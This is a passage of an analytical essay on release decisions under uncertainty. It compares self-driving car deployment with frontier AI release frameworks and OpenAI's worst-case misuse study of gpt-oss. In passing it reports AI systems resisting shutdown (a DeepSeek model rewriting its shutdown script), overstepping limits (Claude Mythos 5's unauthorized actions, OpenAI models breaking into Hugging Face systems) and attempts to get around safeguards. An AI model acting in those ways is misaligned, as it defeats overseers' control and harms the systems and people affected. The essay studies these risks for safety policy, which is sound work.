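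This conclusion depends entirely on which futures the analysis includes and which deaths it counts. It may look very secure because reaching it doesn't require a probability, a horizon or a critical loss.

Suppose automated cars drive 10 percent of all miles and are 10 percent safer than people. Human drivers would have caused 3,700 deaths on those miles, and the automated cars cause 3,330, so releasing them reduces total road deaths by 370. But a regulator who counts only deaths in crashes of automated cars would count 3,330 deaths from release and none from waiting, and under min-max would wait until the cars never killed anyone. A manufacturer has a similar incentive, since it may have to pay compensation for the 3,330 deaths and earns nothing for the 370 it prevents.

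Robust satisficing can favor waiting too, if the requirement is about the cars and not about total deaths. Suppose the regulator insists that automated cars be no more dangerous than human drivers, and asks how far their true death rate could exceed the estimate before they broke that limit:

| Policy | Estimated death rate (human drivers = 1) | Largest tolerable error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
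| Release at 10% safer | 0.9 | 11% |
| Release at 75% safer | 0.25 | 300% |
| Release at 90% safer | 0.1 | 900% |

A regulator could easily misjudge a car's safety by 11 percent. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars more than 12 years of driving day and night. Showing a 10 percent improvement would take over 20 billion miles and more than 200 deaths, because so small a difference is hard to tell from chance. A regulator applying the 10 percent policy would therefore have to rely on less serious crashes and simulations, and might allow cars that are more dangerous than human drivers.

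Even releasing cars that are slightly worse than human drivers might eventually save lives. Kalra suggested in the same article that such cars could become safer sooner if developers learned enough from having them on the road.

### What the futures leave out

Kalra also warned that a major backlash against one crash could "grind the industry to a halt". None of the 500 futures can have included a permanent halt that only early release would cause, because waiting would have saved more lives in that future. Adding one to RAND's worked pair changes the answer. Here an early crash ends the industry for good, while cars first released in 2040 succeed as before:

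| Policy | Lives saved, no backlash | Lives saved, permanent halt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer | 1,100,000 | about 0 | 580,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 580,000 | 580,000 | 520,000 |

Waiting now has the better worst case and the smaller maximum regret. Under robust satisficing, a planner would wait if the goal were to save at least 500,000 lives, but would release early if the goal were at least a million, because waiting never saves that many. A planner willing to use probabilities would release early unless the chance of a permanent halt was above about 47 percent.

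The assumptions in this example favor waiting. If the industry instead recovered by 2040, early release would do about as well as waiting even in the bad case. Late release could also provoke a backlash, since cars that were 90 percent safer and drove 80 percent of all miles would still kill about 3,000 people a year, given the 2016 level of road deaths.

The RAND report ends by suggesting that "a middle ground" may save the most lives, because the public may not accept cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. This is a sensible political judgment, but the report's comparison doesn't support it. In that comparison, releasing cars when they were 10 percent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

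Learning from deployment could also be slower than Kalra and Groves assumed, but that alone would not make waiting better. They found that early release and waiting led to comparable numbers of deaths when the cars improved rapidly without wide use, a combination they considered implausible. Waiting would save more lives only if early release made later cars less safe than they would otherwise be. Kalra wrote in 2016 that this might happen if manufacturers made their cars only as safe as the law required. On the rough figures above, cars that stayed 10 percent safer than human drivers would save at most 150,000 lives, compared with 580,000 saved by waiting. A regulator could guard against this by raising the standard on a fixed schedule, which is not one of the three policies.

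The total number of deaths also doesn't show who dies. If 500 fewer people died inside cars and 130 more cyclists died, the total would fall by 370, but *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that such a trade may be unethical. The cyclists would bear a new risk so that other people could travel more safely. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends that a release standard account for whether vulnerable road users face more risk, and not rely on a national fatality rate. Separate limits for drivers, pedestrians and cyclists would do this, just as separate limits would for a company and the public.

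*Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (Mozes, 2017) quotes Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), who called RAND's analysis "deeply speculative" because people still disagreed about how to measure the cars' safety. Nine years later, in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's chief executive complained that people had expected automated cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" human drivers' record. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and said this had no influence on its report.

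### What happened after 2017

The association changed its tone after a study of Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo followed none of RAND's three policies. It runs a taxi service that it has extended city by city, rather than selling cars to the public.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) say in *Rise of the machines* that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut programs down. In the first, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. In the second, in San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, and the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

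But other companies carried on. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. So far the backlash has been disastrous for individual companies but has not stopped the industry, so the permanent halt in the table looks less likely than it did in 2017.

#### The safety figures

Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) carried out an independent check. Until June 2025 operators had to report even trivial bumps, while many human drivers report nothing, so the researchers read the operators' crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.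 Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that covered only 7.1 million miles.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Compared with | Injury crashes | Police-reported or reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Waymo comparison | 7.1 million | Human benchmarks from earlier research | 80% fewer | 55% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, to 2024 | 222 billion human miles in the same areas and years | 81% fewer | 68% fewer |
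| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Average drivers on surface streets, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 82% fewer | Not among its main figures |

Waymo is well past RAND's 10 percent standard on all of these measures. Whether it has passed the 75 percent standard depends on which crashes count. The results also vary by place. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, and an increase of 4 percent in Austin, where the sample was small.

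Waymo reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86 percent fewer that injure cyclists. Lin worried that overall safety might improve while pedestrians and cyclists were hurt more often, but so far this hasn't happened with Waymo's fleet.

Some of the difference in how often automated and human crashes injure someone is unrelated to driving skill. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it, and calculated that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference. The average human driver is also a debatable standard because, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out, the average includes drunk drivers. Comparing robotaxis with that average overstates the lives saved when one replaces a sober taxi driver and understates them when it replaces a drunk driver.

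Much less is known about other operators. Teoh and colleagues counted 10 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Zoox, another robotaxi company, but couldn't calculate a rate because Zoox doesn't publish its mileage. Tesla reports more miles between collisions when its supervised driving system is on, but a person is watching the road and can take over, so the figure measures the car and the driver together.

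#### Was the forecast right?

RAND was right that a car didn't need to be perfect to prevent injuries, but its argument that fast learning requires wide use looks weaker. Waymo had an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million driverless miles, while Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year. This is close to the rapid improvement without wide use that Kalra and Groves thought implausible. A 75 percent standard, applied to injuries, might have delayed a city taxi service very little. But someone had to allow those driverless miles before anyone could measure the reduction, so a small early release was still valuable.

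The reduction in injury crashes then barely changed while the mileage grew 38-fold. Learning may still have continued, because Waymo moved into new areas during that time and about half of its remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. In those collisions, the automated car is usually the one hit from behind, which better driving can't always prevent.

Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a California freeway on November 5, 2026. Six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The state had restricted them after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had made changes to fix the problem, but it recurred. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the state's complaint of "recurring incursions". Nobody was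 hurt. Waymo paused freeway rides across the country and continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

California requires Waymo to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, which is closer to a robust feasibility test. The state did not base this decision on Waymo's average crash rate, which would not have helped because the company's comparison covers only surface streets. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven in the past may be poor evidence of how safe today's cars are. He thinks robotaxis will need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

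### When failures are shared or permanent

The construction-zone incident involved three cars at one site. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so they can make the same mistake, and a count of past crashes may not show how much harm that could do. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on any day. If the crashes are independent, there is about one a day, and a regulator can measure the rate within months. If they all come from one shared fault, such as a bad update, the average is still one a day, but all 10,000 cars crash together about once every 27 years, so a few years of records would probably show no crashes.

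RAND's argument works best for the first kind of fleet. Each crash harms a few people, developers learn from it, and the benefits of later improvement outweigh the early deaths. Regulators can restrict the cars quickly, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways within a week. But if an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, its first serious failure could do more harm than any later improvement would make up for, and a developer that had published the system's weights could not recall them.

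The loss from delaying release is also harder to estimate for a general-purpose model. Kalra and Groves could start from 37,000 road deaths a year and ask what share of them a safer car would prevent. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to estimate separately what people would do with it in medicine, research and every other field. It would be wrong to assume the loss is zero, but there are no statistics like those on road deaths to measure it.

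## Which rule do AI developers and regulators follow now?

Companies and regulators have had to write release rules for general-purpose AI models without data comparable to road-death statistics. Most of these rules resemble robust feasibility tests, in which a company goes ahead if the model stays within every limit by some margin. The main exception is Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which since February 2026 has mostly weighed risks against benefits. None of the frameworks has a company rank its options by worst case or robustness.

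An analyst applied these labels. The EU's code and the companies' policies don't use terms such as min-max or robust satisficing, and some combine more than one rule.

### The EU's acceptance criteria

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable models. They can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) to help show that they comply. Commitment 4 of the code sets out the release rule.

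Under Measure 4.1, the company defines tiers for each risk. A tier is mainly a level of capability, such as being able to guide an untrained person through making a known poison. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than anything the model has reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

It must also include a safety margin that allows for three possibilities. The danger may grow after the assessment, for instance if the model becomes more capable. The assessment may be inaccurate, as similar assessments have been before, for instance because testers didn't draw out everything the model can do. And somebody may circumvent, disable or subvert the safeguards.

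Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards, and assess the risks again.

In terms of losses, an option passes if

G(r,ũ) + margin ≤ Gc

This is the robust feasibility test, provided the margin covers the largest increase in loss that any error within h0 could cause. The Code gives no figure for the margin or the limit, so the company chooses both and has to justify them.

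A margin that suits one release plan may be much too small for another. In the second version of the developer's example, the best estimate of the loss is 2 for broad release and 5 for limited release. With a limit of 5.5 and a margin of 1 for every option, broad release passes with a total of 3 and limited release fails with a total of 6. But if misuse is 50 percent above the estimate, the loss rises by 4 for broad release and by only 1 for limited release. If the margins are set to match these increases, both options total 6 and fail. The Code requires a margin appropriate for the risk, and a company that used one figure for every release plan could miss that it was too small for some of them.

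The test also leaves out what people lose when a company holds a model back. A company that abandons a model passes automatically, however useful the model would have been. A model kept for internal use still has to pass, because Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as sale.

Commitment 6 of the Code requires companies to protect their models against theft, but it exempts any model that is less capable than one people can already download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But it also means that the least cautious publisher of open models sets the capability level below which the requirement is waived for every company.

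Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). The Commission can therefore overrule a company's judgment that its own risks are acceptable. To do so, it has to argue that the company's criteria, margin or evidence were inadequate, because it can't point to a number in the Code that the company has exceeded.

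### Anthropic's change of rule

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

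Anthropic's original policy was a robust feasibility test with a numerical horizon of uncertainty. The company's tests were supposed to include a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would still be below the threshold if it were scaled up by a factor of six.

Anthropic's policy kept that numerical buffer for about a year. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The October 2024 version replaced the number with a requirement to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. The policy no longer had a unit for measuring that distance, although the requirement sounds like a demand for high robustness.

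The set of threats can change too. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its next level of security had to withstand. The list had previously left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now left out all sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company made the change because the main danger was that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That argument may well be right, but a company that sets its own test can pass it either by improving its security or by shrinking the set of threats, U(h0).

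#### Why the thresholds proved ambiguous

A fixed threshold is useful only if tests can show whether a model has crossed it. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

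Two weeks later Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped that threshold and kept a more distant one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year. This threshold has also been hard to define. Readers couldn't tell whether it meant that AI progress had doubled or that researchers had become twice as productive, so in April Anthropic specified the first meaning. In the policy's example, training uses three times as much computing power in a year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9).

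In July, version 3.4 clarified that AI tools do not cross Anthropic's threshold if they only keep progress from slowing. Suppose annual progress would have slowed to threefold without the tools, but stays at ninefold with them. The tools have doubled the rate, because two years of threefold progress make ninefold progress, but progress is no faster than before. Excluding this case is defensible, because the company wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. But Anthropic revised the definition twice in five months, and an outsider could hardly have checked a model against it. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on December 2, 2026.

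Williams and Freund describe another problem, which affects any pass-or-fail test that a company runs on itself. Anthropic had an incentive to find that its models were still below the threshold, because declaring that one had crossed it would have committed the company to very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

#### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so, why. This is a cost-benefit analysis, but the policy doesn't require a probability for each outcome, so two careful people could read the same report and reach opposite conclusions, like the developer's three analysts.

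Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if it paused while competitors went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of competitors, such as keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The standard it proposes for the industry is a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

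In two situations Anthropic still promises to delay. Both concern models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
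| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The policy works like a feasibility test in the first two situations, but neither looks common. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so one of them will seldom have clear evidence of a long lead. Strong evidence that every rival is careful would be even harder to get. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. Most decisions will therefore fall between the two situations, where Anthropic weighs costs and benefits.

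If the risk from the whole industry is high, and Anthropic wants to proceed partly because its own contribution is small, the policy requires both its board and an independent trust to approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

Williams and Freund think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead will cause less alarm. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", because outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

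Williams and Freund nevertheless became more favorable after studying the policy. The old commitment had allowed exceptions from the start. The first version allowed them only in an extreme emergency, and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that the company would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of its constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep.

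The escape clause makes the change smaller than it first appears, but Anthropic now starts with modest requirements instead of strict ones. Under the old policy, it needed a reason to relax the requirements. Now it needs evidence about its rivals before stricter ones apply.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, "High" and "Critical." OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches "Critical," OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

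This is a feasibility test whose limit is stated in words, not numbers, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether a risk is sufficiently small. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

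The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". The company sets an alert threshold for its tests that a model is meant to cross before it reaches such a level. Once a model reaches the level, the company must complete a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level, before releasing the model. The alert threshold serves as a safety margin, and the safety case is another pass-or-fail decision in which the company interprets the limit itself.

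| Framework | Condition for going ahead | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Every risk is acceptable under the company's own criteria, including a safety margin | Robust feasibility test |
| Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026 | The safeguards for a capability level are ready before a model reaches it | Robust feasibility test with an escape clause |
| Anthropic since version 3.0 | Benefits justify the risks | Weighing, with a feasibility test in two situations |
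| OpenAI | The company has sufficiently minimized the risks | Feasibility test |
| Google DeepMind | The company accepts the safety case | Feasibility test with an early alert |

Evaluators do use min-max thinking within their tests. They often remove a model's safeguards or train it to be as dangerous as they can, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss as an open-weight model. But they use the result to decide whether the model passes, not to compare the worst case of deploying it with the worst case of holding it back.

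### What companies did when they couldn't rule out danger

How a company handles doubtful cases is the best guide to which rule it follows. If the best estimate for a model is below a threshold but other plausible values are above it, a company using a robust rule would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, while one relying on its best estimate would treat the model as safe.

In May 2025 Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it couldn't rule it out. It released the model with the stronger safeguards, as a robust test requires. The new filters affected only a narrow range of requests, so users lost little if Opus 4 was in fact below the threshold.

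Nine months later, Anthropic handled doubt about Opus 4.6 differently. It decided, with less confidence than before, that the model was below the threshold for automated research, and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had promised such reports so that it wouldn't depend entirely on its own subjective assessments. But it didn't treat the model as having crossed the threshold, perhaps partly because the next level of safeguards was much more demanding than a set of filters.

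#### OpenAI's Astra models

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, which makes this another case where uncertainty about a model was treated as a reason for caution.

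OpenAI also had reason for caution because, during a recent test, its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes plans to secure its research environments and expand monitoring of its models' written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework while evaluating a model under it.

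On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections.

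The framework allows this because a Critical rating doesn't forbid release, but makes the decision depend on the safeguards instead of on what the model could do without them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. So the company had considered benefits in choosing how tight to make the limits, even though its written rule is about minimizing risk.

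#### Holding models back

A company that withholds a model from the public can still let its own staff use it to write code and train the next one, or it can stop using the model altogether. "No release" therefore isn't a single option with a known loss. The EU Code and Anthropic's policy both cover internal use, so calling off a launch isn't enough to satisfy either.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to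 improve safety*, adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

No threshold triggered the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and reports that he said the delay was proactive and not a response to a security incident or a credible concern about one. Anthropic therefore paused voluntarily nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which is some evidence against the fear that it would never slow down without a binding rule. But without a published criterion, nobody outside Anthropic can tell in January whether it resumed training because it had solved the problem or because it was falling behind.

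In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they build it. In decision terms, he would rather improve the options than choose among the present ones. That was also the best course for the developer when none of its options passed the feasibility test.

Anthropic had used something closer to a published test a few months earlier. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorized actions. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet certain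 security criteria before returning to its old job.

| Decision | State of the evidence | Response | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | Released with stronger safeguards | Robust feasibility test |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Below the research threshold, with falling confidence | Published a report on sabotage risk | Feasibility test at the best estimate |
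| Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule out the Critical level | Slowed development | Robust feasibility test |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical level confirmed | Released with safeguards and limits | Feasibility test, with some weighing |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No threshold cited | Delayed training by at least six weeks | Judgment without a published test |

### How wrong could the evaluations be?

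None of these frameworks requires a company to calculate how far off its evaluations could be before its decision would change. That distance, ĥ, would be useful even to a company that didn't use it to rank its options.

Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it can complete 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 35 percent when given one attempt at each. The model is below the threshold, and its true ability would have to be 43 percent higher than the measured figure to change the verdict. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked could close that gap with one extra try, because if two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65², or about 58 percent.

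This kind of error is realistic. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as best-of-N (letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer). The company believed the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but it didn't report how large an underestimate would have mattered.

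The same question applies to safeguards. Suppose attackers make 10,000 serious attempts a month to misuse a model, the safeguards stop 99.9 percent of them, and the company can accept 20 successes a month. The company expects 10 successes, but it would exceed its limit if the safeguards stopped less than 99.8 percent, and a small test can't detect that difference. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.2 percent of attempts succeed, testers would need about 1,500 independent attempts with no successes. Even if the true rate were the expected 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no successes would be only 22 percent, so a good system would usually need a longer test. Real attackers also learn from each other's successes, so a rate measured on a fixed list of attempts may be far too low.

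The EU Code comes closest to requiring companies to report this distance. Under Measure 7.2, a company must report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for going ahead "would no longer hold". A company could comply by writing that its justification would fail if somebody found a reliable way around the safeguards. A specific threshold would be far more informative, for example that the justification fails if more than 0.2 percent of attempts to get around the safeguards succeed. The Commission could then compare that figure with the company's test results and with what happens after release.

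The Code's safety margin must also account for how accurate similar assessments have been. Zhao and colleagues used this information to set a radius from past errors. Their method needs at least 19 comparable cases for a 95 percent success rate, and the company would have to know how wrong each assessment had been. Few developers can have that many assessments that later evidence has corrected, and models change so quickly that the old cases may not be comparable.

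A company can learn something sooner by comparing two groups of testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways around the filters against biological weapons. The company compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who earned rewards for finding flaws between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders together, and Anthropic recorded this goal as completed in October.

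Such a comparison could also indicate how many flaws both groups missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the internal system finds 40 flaws, the outsiders find 30, and 20 are on both lists. The internal system has found two thirds of the flaws the outsiders found. If it has also found two thirds of all flaws, there are 60, and since the two groups have found 50 different ones, about 10 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws first. But even a low estimate gives the company a reason to choose one safety margin over another.

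Anthropic tried to set the margin in advance with the sixfold buffer, then abandoned it because the science wasn't good enough. That was a fair reason not to trust the number six, but Anthropic could have kept reporting distances, because calculating how large an error would reverse a decision doesn't require knowing how large the error is. Most objections to Ben-Haim's approach don't undermine this part of it, and a company could use it alongside any of the rules in the table.

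Robust methods could also help with choosing among release plans, but in April 2026 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that decision methods such as RDM remain largely untested for frontier AI. One obstacle is that RDM needs a model that turns each set of assumptions into an outcome. The analysts in Sussex had a simulator that could replay 50 years of river flows. An AI developer would need a simulator that estimates harm from an AI model's capabilities, its safeguards and the number of attackers, and the developer has few past cases to check those estimates against. The developer could start with a narrow question, such as which combinations of safeguard failures and attack rates would make a limited release of a model capable of hacking worse than a three-month delay.

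## What can a worst-case test before an open-weight release establish?

A developer can end a limited release by cutting off its users, but it can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published, because everyone who has downloaded them keeps a working copy. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company cannot add safeguards or revoke access after such a release.

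Underestimating a model's harm does more damage after an open release because the developer can't withdraw the weights. In an invented example, a model does more harm each month than its developer expected. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after three months, each extra $1 million of monthly harm adds $3 million to the loss. If the weights are released and stay in use for three years, it adds $36 million. With the same margin below the critical loss, the open release can therefore tolerate an error in estimated monthly harm only a twelfth as large. The benefits of an open release also last longer, but a developer that holds the weights back can still publish them later.

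People who download a model can also alter it and run it without the filters on the company's servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes tests by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. It tried 12 percent of the time with the provider's guardrails and 40 percent without them, and only the second figure is relevant to an open release.

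Someone who wants to misuse a model can study its published weights before deciding what to do with them. That person is a real case of the hostile opponent in min-max, who is usually only a way of picturing the rule.

### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI therefore also tested versions it did not plan to publish. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how capable a determined misuser could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed that the misuser had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own best methods, which few misusers could match.

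OpenAI compared the altered versions with its "High" capability level, with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below that level, and with other open models.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "High" level | Below | Below |
| OpenAI o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others; about equal on average in outside tests | Worse on every test |
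| Other open models | Strongest overall, but on most tests another model came close | Not compared |

In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach this level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

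The first row is a robust feasibility test that uses capability in place of loss. The model passes if no misuser with resources up to h0 could bring it to the "High" level. The last row instead measures how much the release would add to what people could already download. This comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss would add, because OpenAI didn't try to maximize the other open models' capabilities in the same way.

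Passing a worst-case test is weaker evidence of safety than the name suggests. OpenAI tried several approaches and none reached the threshold, but someone misusing the model might find a better one, as can happen with attacks on image classifiers. OpenAI says its cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds on what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues add that their data sets were fairly small and their tools basic. The study established that one skilled team failed to make the model dangerous by OpenAI's standard, which is useful evidence but doesn't show the most that others could do.

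### How much more effort would have been enough?

The study tested the model at one level of effort and did not report how much more effort would have brought it to "High". Suppose that a score of 36 on some test counts as dangerous, and that two models, V and W, both score 30 after a misuser has spent $1 million on them. V gains 2 points each time the budget grows tenfold, so it reaches 36 at $1 billion. W gains 12 points for the same increase, so it reaches 36 at about $3.2 million. Both models pass a test with a $1 million budget, but W has very little robustness to a larger one.

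The difference matters more as tools improve. If the cost of a given result halves every year, a misuser with $1 million could make W dangerous after about 20 months and V after about ten years. A company that hosts W could retest it each year and withdraw it in time, but one that publishes W needs a margin that will last as long as people might use the model.

Wallace and colleagues provide some evidence about how much difference extra effort would make. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75 percent on professional-level hacking contests. They thought a well-funded attacker might manage that many against software it could study privately, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Several other ways of improving the hacking scores each added at most four percentage points. This suggests that a little more effort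 of the same kinds would not have changed the conclusion about cybersecurity, but it doesn't show what a much larger budget or a new method could achieve.

A robustness curve would have shown the effort needed to reach each level of capability. Readers could then have looked up the effort needed to pass their own limits, which for a health ministry might be stricter than OpenAI's. The curve would have been rough because each point requires an expensive experiment, but testing at even two or three budgets would have shown whether gpt-oss was more like V or W.

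### What the outside reviewers could check

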